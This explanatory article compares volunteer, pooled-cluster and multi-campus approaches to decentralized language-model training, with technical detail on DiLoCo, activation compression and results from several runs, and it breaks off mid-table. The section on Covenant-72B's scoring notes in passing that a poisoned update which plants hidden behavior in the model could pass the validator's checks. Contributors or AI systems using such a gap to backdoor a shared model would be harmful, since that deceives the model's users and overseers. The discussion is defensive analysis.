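# Volunteer networks, pooled clusters and multi-campus runs: what "decentralized AI training" refers to and how far each could go

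## Three arrangements that are all called decentralized training

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on computers in several places, connected by links much slower than the wiring inside a datacenter. Developers normally train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on thousands of identical chips in one building or on one campus, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Over the past several years researchers have loosened that requirement, and "decentralized training" now refers to projects that share little besides their methods.

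Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, the startup Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), largely on graphics cards that outsiders connected over the internet. *Agora*, the company's technical report on the run (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), counts 330 outside machines over the 40 days, with about 60 connected at a time for most of the run. Most of the outside machines had consumer cards.

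INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, came out of a different kind of collaboration. Only approved participants could join, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covenant-72B* when they compare it with their own run. Training used up to 112 H100s, which are NVIDIA datacenter chips, across 14 machines with the usual eight chips each.

In April 2026 Google announced that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. No one outside the company contributed to the run. Its purpose, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), was to let one training job use chips in distant datacenters and continue when some of them fail.

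These runs are examples of a volunteer network, of pooled clusters and of a multi-campus run. A volunteer network trains a model on machines that many unrelated people own for other purposes and connect over ordinary internet links. Pooled clusters are datacenter-grade servers or whole clusters, whether rented, company-owned or national, that several parties contribute to one run. In a multi-campus run a single developer spreads its own job over distant datacenters that it controls. Four questions tell them apart. (A node, or peer, is one unit taking part in a run, and its size varies enormously.)

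| | Volunteer network | Pooled clusters | Multi-campus run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware? | Many unrelated people | Several companies, institutes, cloud providers or states | One developer, or a supplier under its control |
| What is one node? | A home PC, often with a single graphics card | An eight-GPU server or a cluster | A whole datacenter |
| What link joins the nodes? | Ordinary home or office internet | Internet connections between datacenters | Usually dedicated fiber |
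| Who decides who takes part? | Anyone who meets the organizer's technical requirements | Usually an organizer with a list of approved parties | The developer alone |
| Example | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-1 | Google's 12-billion-parameter run |

The literature often calls a run permissionless if anyone who meets the technical requirements can join, and whitelisted if the organizer must approve participants. The requirements for either kind of run can be cheap or expensive to meet.

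Multi-campus runs are the least experimental of the three. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across multiple sites, as the head of its cloud business told the trade publication DCD. NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters about 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the usual approach, in which companies lay long-distance fiber and reserve it for training traffic. Google's test in 2026 was an exception because it needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between datacenters can supply.

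### What a training run does and why the nodes must exchange updates

A language model consists of its parameters and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Training adjusts the parameters in repeated steps. In each step, the computer splits a batch of fresh text into tokens (words or fragments of words), runs the model on them and measures how far off the predictions were, which is called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how much and in which direction a small change to each parameter would move the loss. An optimizer, which is a rule for turning gradients into changes, then adjusts all the parameters slightly. Pluralis-8B was trained for 60,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each, or about 500 billion tokens in total. The run took 3.08 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual unit for the size of a training run).

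Many machines can share a training step because the gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its parts. In data parallelism, each node keeps a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The nodes average their gradients and apply the same update to every replica, so the replicas stay identical. If ten nodes never exchanged anything, they would produce ten different models, each trained on a tenth of the data. To keep the replicas identical, every node has to send and receive at least one number per parameter at every step.

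Connections inside a datacenter are fast enough to make this communication practical. According to Avraham and colleagues, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and neighboring servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second. A decent internet connection carries hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of the rate between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers the extreme case of training a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. A single exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

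Data parallelism also requires each node to hold the whole model. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights of Pluralis-8B alone would fill about 34 gigabytes, but the run accepted graphics cards with only 24 gigabytes of memory. Model parallelism avoids this problem by dividing the model among the nodes. One method, tensor parallelism, splits the multiplications inside each layer, which requires so much communication that developers normally confine it to one server. Another, pipeline parallelism, gives each node a few consecutive layers. Each node sends its layers' output, called activations, to whichever node holds the next layers, and gradients travel the same route in reverse.

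Pluralis split its model into seven such stages and kept several replicas of each, so its run combined pipeline and data parallelism and no contributor held the complete model. The activations passed between stages are also large. One sequence of 4,096 tokens produces about 671 megabits at each boundary, which takes several seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis therefore designed the model to keep activations within a small subspace and sent only their coordinates in it, which made the messages a hundred times smaller.

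### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

For data parallelism the best-known remedy is to exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed letting the replicas drift apart for hundreds of steps and reconciling them only now and then. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. One round goes as follows, with k workers that each train one replica:

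1. Every worker copies the shared model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Every worker trains its copy alone for H "inner" steps, using a standard optimizer and its own portion of the data, and ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. Every worker subtracts its result from the starting point: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The workers average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as though it were a gradient and takes one step from θ. This yields the new shared model, and the next round begins.

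Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers, training separately, move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08. If the outer step simply subtracts that average, the parameter becomes 0.92, the mean of the two workers' values. Douillard and colleagues found that the model improved when the outer optimizer used Nesterov momentum, a rule that carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

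In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight workers trained a small model of 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps, exchanging updates every 500 steps (H = 500). This took 128 exchanges, whereas ordinary data parallelism would have required 64,000, one per step. A parameter difference contains as many numbers as a gradient, so each exchange is the same size and total traffic falls by a factor of 500. At 32 bits per number, each worker would upload roughly 77 gigabytes over the run instead of 38 terabytes.

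Surprisingly, DiLoCo reached a slightly better perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) than ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing and data, 15.02 against 15.30. Both runs started from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of conventional training, but in a separate test, starting from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1 points. The number of inner steps can also be changed from 500. Perplexity was 2.9 percent higher with 1,000 inner steps than with 50, so whoever runs the training can accept somewhat lower quality in exchange for less traffic. Quality also declines as the number of replicas grows.

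INTELLECT-1 used a more cautious setting of 100 inner steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 32, which together cut traffic about 400-fold. According to Epoch AI, its nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. Those 7 minutes reflect a limitation that Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team describes in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The method divides total traffic by H but doesn't reduce peak traffic, because the numbers for the whole model still have to cross the link at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at staggered times while training continues.

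The five steps don't depend on who owns a worker or how large it is. A worker can be one machine or an entire cluster that uses fast links and any kind of parallelism internally. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow, describes the ideal case as a replica whose chips are all in one place. This arrangement suits both pooled clusters and multi-campus runs. Google's 2026 version adds a central program that merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, so a broken site does not delay the others.

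Volunteers can also use DiLoCo if a replica fits on one volunteer's machine or can be split across a group of machines. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) proposes a variant for consumer-grade connections in which the replicas stay close to one another but never match exactly. Pluralis used a related method, in which the replicas of each stage trained separately and averaged a random 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps. This requires one four-hundredth of the traffic of averaging all the weights at every step.

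Unlike groups in the other two arrangements, a developer with its own fiber can buy enough bandwidth to synchronize at every step instead of using DiLoCo. In Epoch AI's plan for a single training run across 23 sites, the network adds less than 1 percent to the cost of building the datacenters.

### Why two categories are not enough

One name probably came to cover all three arrangements because their algorithms overlap. The most careful attempt to separate them comes from policy research. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that policy debate often conflates two kinds of training. It proposes calling training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of compute, and "decentralised" when a community provides the compute and no central entity coordinates the process.

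They illustrate this with a four-quadrant figure that plots the number of contributing parties against the number of locations. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the example of one party in one location, which is ordinary centralized training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the example of one party in many locations (distributed), and INTELLECT-1 of many parties in many locations (decentralized). The remaining quadrant, where many parties would bring their hardware to one location, contains only a question mark.

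The distinction between GPT-4.5 and INTELLECT-1 matters because a government that wanted to oversee or stop a run would face very different tasks in the two cases. The word "decentralised" causes confusion because it covers both where the hardware comes from and who is in charge. INTELLECT-1 had outside contributors, but somebody had to approve them, so it meets only half of the definition. Pluralis-8B meets no more of it, because Pluralis operated the gatekeeper program that decided which nodes could join, and ran the first and last stages of the model and four nodes in each stage between. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol is yet fully decentralised.

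Nothing fits a strict reading of the category, then, and a loose reading is too broad. The loose reading includes INTELLECT-1's 14 datacenter servers, yet Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent some 280,000 GPUs for protein simulations, as the precedent for its possible scale. They seem aware of the difference, since they recommend, among other work, estimating the computing power available from consumer GPUs and from datacenter GPUs in small and medium-sized clusters. But they use one term for both, even though these are separate stocks of hardware with separate owners.

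Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing for AI, groups these arrangements differently. It calls all three "decentralized training" but distinguishes runs in which a large company links its own sites from runs over the internet. The internet runs involve "thousands of small datacenters, or individual consumers" that pool spare computing power, and Epoch AI names Pluralis, Prime Intellect and another startup, Nous Research, as all pursuing this vision. But small datacenters and consumers have little in common except that neither is a large technology company. A small datacenter has high-end chips, a good connection and an owner who needs to earn money from it, while a consumer has a slow uplink and a graphics card that was already paid for, perhaps for playing games.

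Kryś and colleagues sort runs by the number of parties, and Epoch AI sorts them by the size of the company and the type of link. Neither scheme has a separate category for pooled clusters, so both put a rack of H100s in the same category as a gaming PC. Pooled clusters resemble volunteer networks in having several contributors and using the internet, but they resemble multi-campus runs in their hardware. A division into two categories cannot reflect both resemblances.

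Technical papers follow neither scheme. Lidin and colleagues call INTELLECT-1 "globally distributed", while Kryś, Sharma and Egan use it as their example of "decentralised". *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* uses "decentralized" for collaborators who are separate both geographically and administratively, which would exclude the Google and NVIDIA runs but include everything else.

### Runs that fall between the arrangements

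Some projects are hard to place in any of the three categories, such as a startup that rents two or more distant clusters and trains a single model on them. Prime Intellect did something close to this before INTELLECT-1. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes training a model of 1.1 billion parameters on four servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each with eight H100s and each hosted by a different cloud provider. The links between them carried 127 to 935 megabits per second, and the servers trained independently for about 67 minutes before synchronizing for about 5 minutes.

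One company controlled everything, so on the question of who decides, this run was like a multi-campus run. On the other three questions it was like pooled clusters: the machines had several owners, the nodes were servers, and the internet linked them. How to classify it depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to judge whether a regulator could find a responsible party, control matters most, and the run had a single developer. If it is to forecast size, the run belongs with pooled clusters, because hardware matters more and a startup of this kind can train only on what it can afford to rent.

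The opposite case is an open network with a very high threshold for joining. Covenant-72B was permissionless, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, NVIDIA datacenter chips of a later generation than the H100. Although its admission rules resemble those of a volunteer network, it is better described as a set of pooled clusters, since hardly anyone has such a server at home for other purposes.

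Even Pluralis-8B does not fit neatly into one category. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that the company's runs combine consumer GPUs at home, machines from the major cloud providers and GPUs that small operators rent out on online marketplaces. The 8B run allowed one model of datacenter card, the L40S, which made up 22 percent of the contributors' nodes. The median node had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a desktop PC normally has, which suggests that many contributors were using servers. Still, a well-equipped enthusiast can meet the entry requirements at home: one card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

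## The case for volunteers' own computers

Many gaming PCs and workstations that people already own sit idle for much of the day. Supporters of volunteer networks argue that a project that could use them would not need to build or rent a datacenter. The usual precedent is Folding@home, which drew on two million volunteer devices during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*. Long (2024) makes the case at length in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay on Pluralis' website.

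Long grants that many small machines may do less work per watt than a datacenter, but argues that they save money in other ways. Machines scattered among homes need no cooling plant, which by Long's figures accounts for about 40 percent of a datacenter's operating costs, and some could run on cheap local power in amounts too small to supply a datacenter. Idle time also costs volunteers less because they bought their cards for other reasons, whereas a datacenter operator loses money whenever a chip waits for data.

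Long's case ultimately rests on size. Long argues that users move to the best model, so an expensive way of training is worthwhile if it can gather more computing power than any one company. This is the weakest step in the argument. Long concedes that Folding@home peaked about two orders of magnitude below what Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024, and relies instead on Bitcoin mining, which has assembled far more hardware. But Bitcoin pays its miners, and most mining now takes place on purpose-built machines in warehouses. The precedent therefore supports paying people to install hardware, but is poor evidence about how much computing power they have idle at home.

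Supporters also care about who owns the result. Long wants a publicly owned competitor to the few companies that now train the largest models. Using idle hardware doesn't guarantee public ownership. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026), Microsoft has proposed training on idle gaming PCs and possibly rewarding their owners, who would presumably gain no claim on the model. Supporters also disagree about what wide ownership means. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, a small model for volunteers to train together, has an MIT license, so anyone may copy it. Pluralis wants a model that no participant can copy whole, so that its value stays with the group that trained it. Pluralis-8B did not meet that goal, because Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and could assemble the whole model from the checkpoints (copies of the weights) it saved from them.

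### Fitting a large model onto small machines

Since a home graphics card rarely has enough memory for a whole large model, this case depends on pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers. Long points out that one layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Training that layer takes several times as much memory, but still far less than the whole model requires.

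An ordinary pipeline stops if one machine fails. SWARM parallelism, a 2023 method, replaces each machine with a group of machines that hold the same layers. A machine with a batch to send on picks any available machine in the next group. Fast machines get more work, and senders skip any that have stopped responding. Long reports that researchers used SWARM to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model over connections of 200 megabits per second, at about half the normal speed.

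The method also relies on what its supporters call the square-cube law, which explains why large models suit slow connections better than small ones do. Let d be the model's width, the number of values that represent each token as it passes between layers. Suppose a stage has L layers and processes T tokens.

1. A layer contains about 12d² parameters, nearly all of them in its large matrices.
2. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through the stage requires about 24 × L × d² × T operations.
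3. The stage sends d numbers per token to the next one, or d × T in total.
4. Dividing the work by the traffic gives 24 × L × d operations for every number sent.

Doubling the width quadruples the computing but only doubles the traffic, so a card of a given speed needs half the bandwidth to stay busy. If the number of tokens in a batch grows in proportion to the width, computing grows with the cube of the width and traffic with the square, hence the name. By the same arithmetic, a faster card needs a faster connection, so a modest gaming card suits a home line better than a top datacenter chip would.

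The effect is real but not nearly large enough by itself. Pluralis-8B has a width of 5,120, and a typical machine in its middle stages took 276 milliseconds to process a microbatch, usually a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. Without compression, sending the result at 200 megabits per second would have taken 3.4 seconds. Closing that gap by width alone would require a model about twelve times as wide, with more than 40 billion parameters in each layer, which is more than any home graphics card could hold.

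Pluralis closed the gap by compressing activations a hundredfold, using a method it published in 2025 as Protocol Models. The method relies on the fact that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which the stages pass along. Pluralis chooses a small set of k directions, the same for every layer, and builds the layers so that their outputs are always combinations of those directions.

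In symbols, U is a matrix with d rows and k columns, one column per direction. Each matrix W that produces a layer's output has the form W = ZUᵀ, and training adjusts only Z. The sum of vectors that lie within the k directions also lies within them. The sender can therefore subtract the fixed part of the token representations, which the receiver already has, multiply the remainder by U and send k numbers per token instead of d. The receiver multiplies by Uᵀ and adds back the fixed part to recover the original exactly. Gradients are compressed the same way on the backward pass. In Pluralis-8B, k was about 51, which cuts the transfer from 3.4 seconds to about 0.03.

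No data is lost in transit, but the layers can no longer write in all 5,120 directions. The model's 8.6 billion trainable parameters correspond to a conventional model of about 12 billion. In smaller experiments with 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found no harm to learning from this restriction. Their comparison for the 8B model doesn't test the restriction, because the centralized reference run had it too. The comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines and doesn't show how an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model would have done.

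The method may work better as models get larger. The 1-billion-parameter model had a width of 2,048 and needed 40 directions. Between the two models, the width grew 2.5-fold, but the number of directions, k, grew only about 1.3-fold. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few to establish a scaling law. They also found that bandwidth above the minimum made no difference to throughput, which depended on delay and the speed of the cards. A fixed delay should matter less with larger models, because each computation takes longer.

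### What volunteers have trained

The first open collaborations were small. In 2021, researchers pretrained a language model with 40 participants and, in related experiments, matched the performance of conventional setups at a fraction of the cost. Training Transformers Together, a public demonstration from the same period, invited anyone to join a run. Its organizers noted that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, trained in less than a week on two gaming cards, whereas GPT-3 would have taken decades on a server with eight datacenter chips. These early collaborative models were small enough for every participant to hold a full copy, so the experiments tested whether strangers' computers could train a model together, but not whether they could share one too big for any single machine.

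Pluralis tried this in September 2025 with Node0-7.5B, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. People could join with a graphics card with only 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide by the GPU rental company Spheron. By Pluralis' own count, the run processed 36.6 billion tokens, or about five per parameter, far too few to produce a competitive model. The machines also had to finish exchanging compressed gradients before every step, so they had to wait for one another. For Pluralis-8B, the company switched to averaging weights occasionally.

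Pluralis-8B remains the most substantial result. It processed 500 billion tokens, almost fourteen times as many as Node0, and ended with a training loss of 2.41. Over the 27,000 steps that the centralized reference run covered, the volunteer run's loss was only slightly higher than the reference's. Per unit of theoretical computing capacity, it processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100s training a similar model. Pluralis had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to decline over 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through the 1.3-trillion-token dataset. Training ended after 60,000 steps, with the learning rate still above 60 percent of its peak. Models usually improve noticeably as the rate falls toward zero, so the same machines could probably have reached a lower loss.

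A larger successor, Pluralis-13B, followed in September 2026 but processed only 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis describes it as a systems test. In the 8B run, central programs called trainers, 745 of them at a time, collected the activations from each stage and forwarded them to the next. In the 13B run, the machines sent activations directly to one another.

CrowdGPT works at a much smaller scale. In 2026 it released Crowd-v1, a model with random starting weights, for participants to download and train together. CrowdGPT gives the model's size as both 502 million and 658 million parameters, and the listed dimensions match the higher figure. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.3 gigabytes. An ordinary gaming card can hold them, so CrowdGPT doesn't need SWARM or Protocol Models. Its success or failure would help show whether a community can organize itself around a model, but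 would show very little about whether home computers can train a large one.

Some kinds of training depend much less on a fast connection. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes an experiment in which Macs that were not cabled together generated the attempts. Generating attempts often takes more than 90 percent of the time, and the Macs' large memory suits it. The setup still needed a datacenter GPU to compute the gradients and update the model.

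### How much of the work was done at home

The 330 outside machines in Pluralis-8B did less of the work than one might expect from their number. Pluralis ran every node itself for the first 5,000 steps. After that, it kept 8 machines in the first stage, 16 in the last and 4 in each of the five middle stages. Outsiders added about 12 machines to each middle stage. Pluralis's dashboard for the run showed outside contributors supplying 8 percent of the computing capacity around 19 May, when the company was just starting to admit them.

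Measurements by Avraham and colleagues from steps 20,000 to 30,000 give a better estimate of the outsiders' share of the computing. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, on 24 machines with a combined theoretical speed of about 12,100 trillion operations per second, or 504 trillion each. If it used the same type of machine in the middle stages, outsiders supplied about 17,600 trillion of the run's total of 39,700 trillion, or 44 percent. But the middle stages reached only about 20 percent of their theoretical speed, compared with 36 to 39 percent in the first and last. At those rates, outsiders did roughly 35 percent of the arithmetic. Their true share may be somewhat lower, because Pluralis' machines had better connections and probably did more work than the outsiders' machines in the same stage.

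Not all of that 35 percent came from homes. The L40S, a datacenter card, made up 29 percent of the connected outside machines in late May and 35 percent a month later. Excluding those machines leaves at most about a quarter of the work for home computers. Even that estimate is generous, because people can also rent gaming cards. Spheron's guide to Node0 explained how to join from a machine rented from Spheron, and listed the RTX 4090 alongside two datacenter chips, the A100 and H100.

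### Machines that leave and participants who cheat

Pluralis-8B is stronger evidence against the reliability objection than against any other. Outside machines left the run 607 times in about five weeks, or about once every 80 minutes, from a fleet of around 60. The average machine stayed for about three and a half days. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, but it used 16,384 chips, and each interruption stopped the whole run.

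Pluralis kept the damage small mainly by ensuring that each machine held little that could be lost. A contributor's machine retained nothing about a sequence after passing on its output, because the trainers stored the intermediate results. If the machine disappeared, the trainers sent later work to other machines. A new machine usually started with an outdated copy of its stage, so for 400 steps it received the averaged weights without influencing them, and for another 100 it processed data to warm up its optimizer. Any machine that failed two of three consecutive averaging rounds shut itself down.

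With these measures in place, the loss rose briefly when a large group of contributors left at once around step 40,000, then recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85 percent.

This stability depended partly on Pluralis' own machines, which were the only ones that computed the averages. If a volunteer had left while computing one, no other machine in the stage could have updated that portion of its weights. The run is good evidence that a core of reliable servers can keep training stable when most of the machines are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the unreliable machines could do so on their own.

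Dishonest participants are harder to deal with. Someone could return false gradients to save electricity or to sabotage the model. In Pluralis-8B, a gatekeeper program checked that each new participant was running an unmodified copy of the software and then issued them a signed credential. Other machines verified this credential before accepting a connection. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel participants by not renewing theirs. Pluralis also accepted progress reports only from trainers with the right signature.

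All of this establishes who is taking part and what software they started with, but not that a given gradient is correct, and a determined attacker controls the machine the software runs on. Long left the verification of computing to later essays. An obvious remedy is to repeat a random sample of the work on a second machine and compare the answers, but the averaging method in Pluralis-8B makes this awkward. The weights on machines in the same stage diverge between rounds, so two machines that are both working correctly will return different gradients for the same data. A checker would need the exact weights the first machine used, and the design is meant to avoid sending that kind of traffic over home connections. The failures that Avraham and colleagues deliberately introduced were sudden departures, which are easier to detect than plausible but falsified gradients.

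### What would strengthen the case

Pluralis had no trouble finding volunteers for its 8B run. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and the company admitted 208 of them, never many more than 60 at once. Using many volunteers at once is harder than finding them. Adding machines to a stage makes the copies of that stage drift further apart, so Pluralis declined to add more even to the last stage, which was slowing down the rest. At 12 volunteers per stage, a thousand contributors would fill more than 80 stages, but Pluralis-8B has only 32 layers to divide among them. A network of thousands needs either a much deeper model or a way to keep many more copies in agreement.

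Another run with a larger model and the same division of labor would add little evidence, since Pluralis' servers might again do most of the computing. A run would be most persuasive if several hundred or more home computers did nearly all of the computing, including the first and last stages and the averaging, and the resulting model matched a conventional one trained with the same amount of computing. The organizers would have to record which machines were rented. They should also plant some participants who return false results, and report how many the network caught.

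## The case for pools of rented or national clusters

A university, a startup or a mid-sized country may be able to buy or rent a few racks of datacenter chips but have no prospect of getting tens of thousands of chips. With a few racks, it can train a small model quickly or a large one very slowly. Supporters of pooled clusters argue that several such parties could combine their hardware and train a large model in months. DiLoCo and similar methods make the slow links between sites tolerable if each party trains its own replica of the model.

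Pooling servers also avoids some of the problems with home computers. The latest eight-GPU servers can each hold a 70-billion-parameter model, so their owners don't have to send activations over the internet for every piece of text. Twenty server owners are easier to coordinate than a thousand owners of gaming PCs, but very few people have such a server.

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, illustrates how much time pooling can save. In each 20-minute round, a participating server took 30 steps on batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or 11.8 million tokens per round and about 9,800 per second. At that rate, one server would have needed about three and a half years to process the run's 1.1 trillion tokens. With 17 servers, the average number contributing at a time, the training would take about 80 days.

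Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a political argument for this kind of training. In issue 449 of the AI research newsletter *ImportAI*, Clark (2026) suggests that distributed training could shift the frontier from a few "compute singletons", such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to a "larger federated collective". Clark adds that this requires distributed training to catch up. Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips, whereas developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands. Clark can also imagine a more modest outcome, in which distributed training produces many of the models that run on people's own devices, while most cloud models remain proprietary.

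A pool could close that gap by adding members or by recruiting larger ones, and the choice affects how much computing it wastes. Epoch AI calculates that going from one replica to eight has the same effect on a DiLoCo run as losing a third of its compute. A very rough extrapolation to 10,000 replicas suggests that the run would need six times as much compute as a centralized one. A pool of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 replicas if each eight-GPU server held one, but only eight if the chips were in eight large clusters that each held one. Clark's collective would therefore work much better as a federation of a few large clusters, but few organizations outside the leading companies own clusters of 12,500 chips.

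### The earlier internet runs and their results

The best-known runs over the internet used datacenter servers. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 1 trillion tokens using 14 approved servers. Epoch AI estimates from the developers' reported test results that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained conventionally around the same time with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that pooling did little harm, although a small model specialized in programming is an odd comparison.

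Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, also admitted only approved participants. It used an optimizer called DeMo, which reduces traffic by sending the largest changes first and holding back small ones until they add up. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from its first training run. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which random guessing would score about 25 percent. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests in the comparison. Lidin and colleagues describe the project as ongoing, so a later checkpoint may be better.

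Prime Intellect moved away from pooling as its models grew. For INTELLECT-2, it used reinforcement learning to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes generated the attempts the model learned from, using four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they don't know whether decentralized training was the cause.

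Its successor was much larger, with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had the best results for its size in mathematics, programming and reasoning. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained it in a centralized setting. The company already had working software for pooled training, so its choice suggests that even supporters of pooling prefer a single cluster when they can get one, and that pooling appeals mainly to those who can't.

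### How Covenant-72B selected and rewarded contributions

Covenant-72B is the largest pooled run with a well-documented result. It took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens for AI-related work. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by the organizer, dates the launch to 12 September 2025 and describes eight B200s, or the equivalent, as the minimum for a participant "to be competitive". Each round had six steps:

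1. Every participant started from the same model and trained its replica for 20 minutes on text that the system had assigned to it.
2. The participant compressed the resulting change more than 146-fold and uploaded it to a cloud storage folder that the others could read.
3. A validator, meaning a participant who had staked tokens and judged the others' work, ran quick checks on all the submissions. One check was whether the sender's replica still matched the shared model.
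4. For some of the participants, the validator applied the change to the model and measured how much the loss fell on a small sample of text.
5. The validator combined these measurements with each participant's record from earlier rounds and selected at most 20 submissions.
6. All participants downloaded the selected submissions, averaged them and updated their replicas.

The scoring system, called Gauntlet, also determined how many tokens each participant earned. To catch people who copied others' work, the validator compared how much each update reduced the loss on a sample of the participant's assigned text and on a sample of other text. An update computed from the assigned text should reduce the loss more on that text. If the loss fell more on the other text, the participant received a negative score. The system also scaled every update relative to the median size, so no participant could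 dominate the average by sending a very large one.

Gauntlet deals with part of the cheating problem that Pluralis left open. It measures whether an update improves the model, rather than comparing two machines' answers. A validator can do this because it has the whole model and each submission is a change to the whole model. But an update that lowers the loss and also plants some hidden behavior would presumably pass.

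On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions. Some went unused because the organizers deliberately kept more participants active than they needed, so that a replacement was ready whenever somebody left. Others failed the checks. About three in ten updates never reached the model, which is a considerable cost when each represents 20 minutes on an expensive server. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and the true number may be higher because Lidin and colleagues counted network identities, which can change hands.

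Open admission also made the run hard to plan. When participation was lower than expected, the organizers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps so the run could reach its target number of tokens. They couldn't count the tokens exactly, because participants sent only their updates and could speed up their own software. Covenant AI estimated the total from the number of participants, the intended batch size and the rate of failed uploads.

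Anyone could join the run, but it still depended on a few central parts, and the organizer still controlled how it worked. The validator with the largest stake, or the most trusted one, normally kept the checkpoints that newcomers loaded. Covenant AI admitted that its validator had been unstable, sometimes because it ran out of memory, and that this could put participants out of step with the shared model. The company also shortened the rounds when it noticed participants had become faster.

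### Whether participants owned or rented their servers

Neither Lidin and colleagues nor Covenant AI reports who owned the servers, but prices give some indication. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's report on a rival project, puts the cost of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026, or slightly less than $100,000 for 80 days. *Templar's Exit*, a post on Own Your Mind's personal blog, estimates that buying eight B200s costs $240,000 to $320,000. Someone who wanted to take part only in this run would have saved a lot by renting, while a company with idle servers would have used those. Covenant AI was also building a marketplace for rented computing power, designed with its training runs in mind. Renting seems likely to have been common, but this evidence is indirect.

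Ownership matters because a server its owner wasn't using adds computing power that would have gone to waste, while a rented server was already on the market and the organizers had to pay the market price for it. At $50 an hour each, the 24 or so servers active at a time would have cost about $2.4 million over the whole run. A startup with that much money could rent the same number of chips in one place, if a provider had them available, and avoid having to coordinate strangers.

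In Covenant-72B, participants instead covered their own costs and received tokens, so the organizer didn't need to raise the whole sum in advance. Such a pool can grow as long as people expect the tokens to be worth more than they spend on electricity or rent. It can also shrink quickly when the token price falls, for reasons unrelated to training.

### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with earlier models trained over the internet and with two conventionally trained models of similar size. The compute figures below use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

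| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
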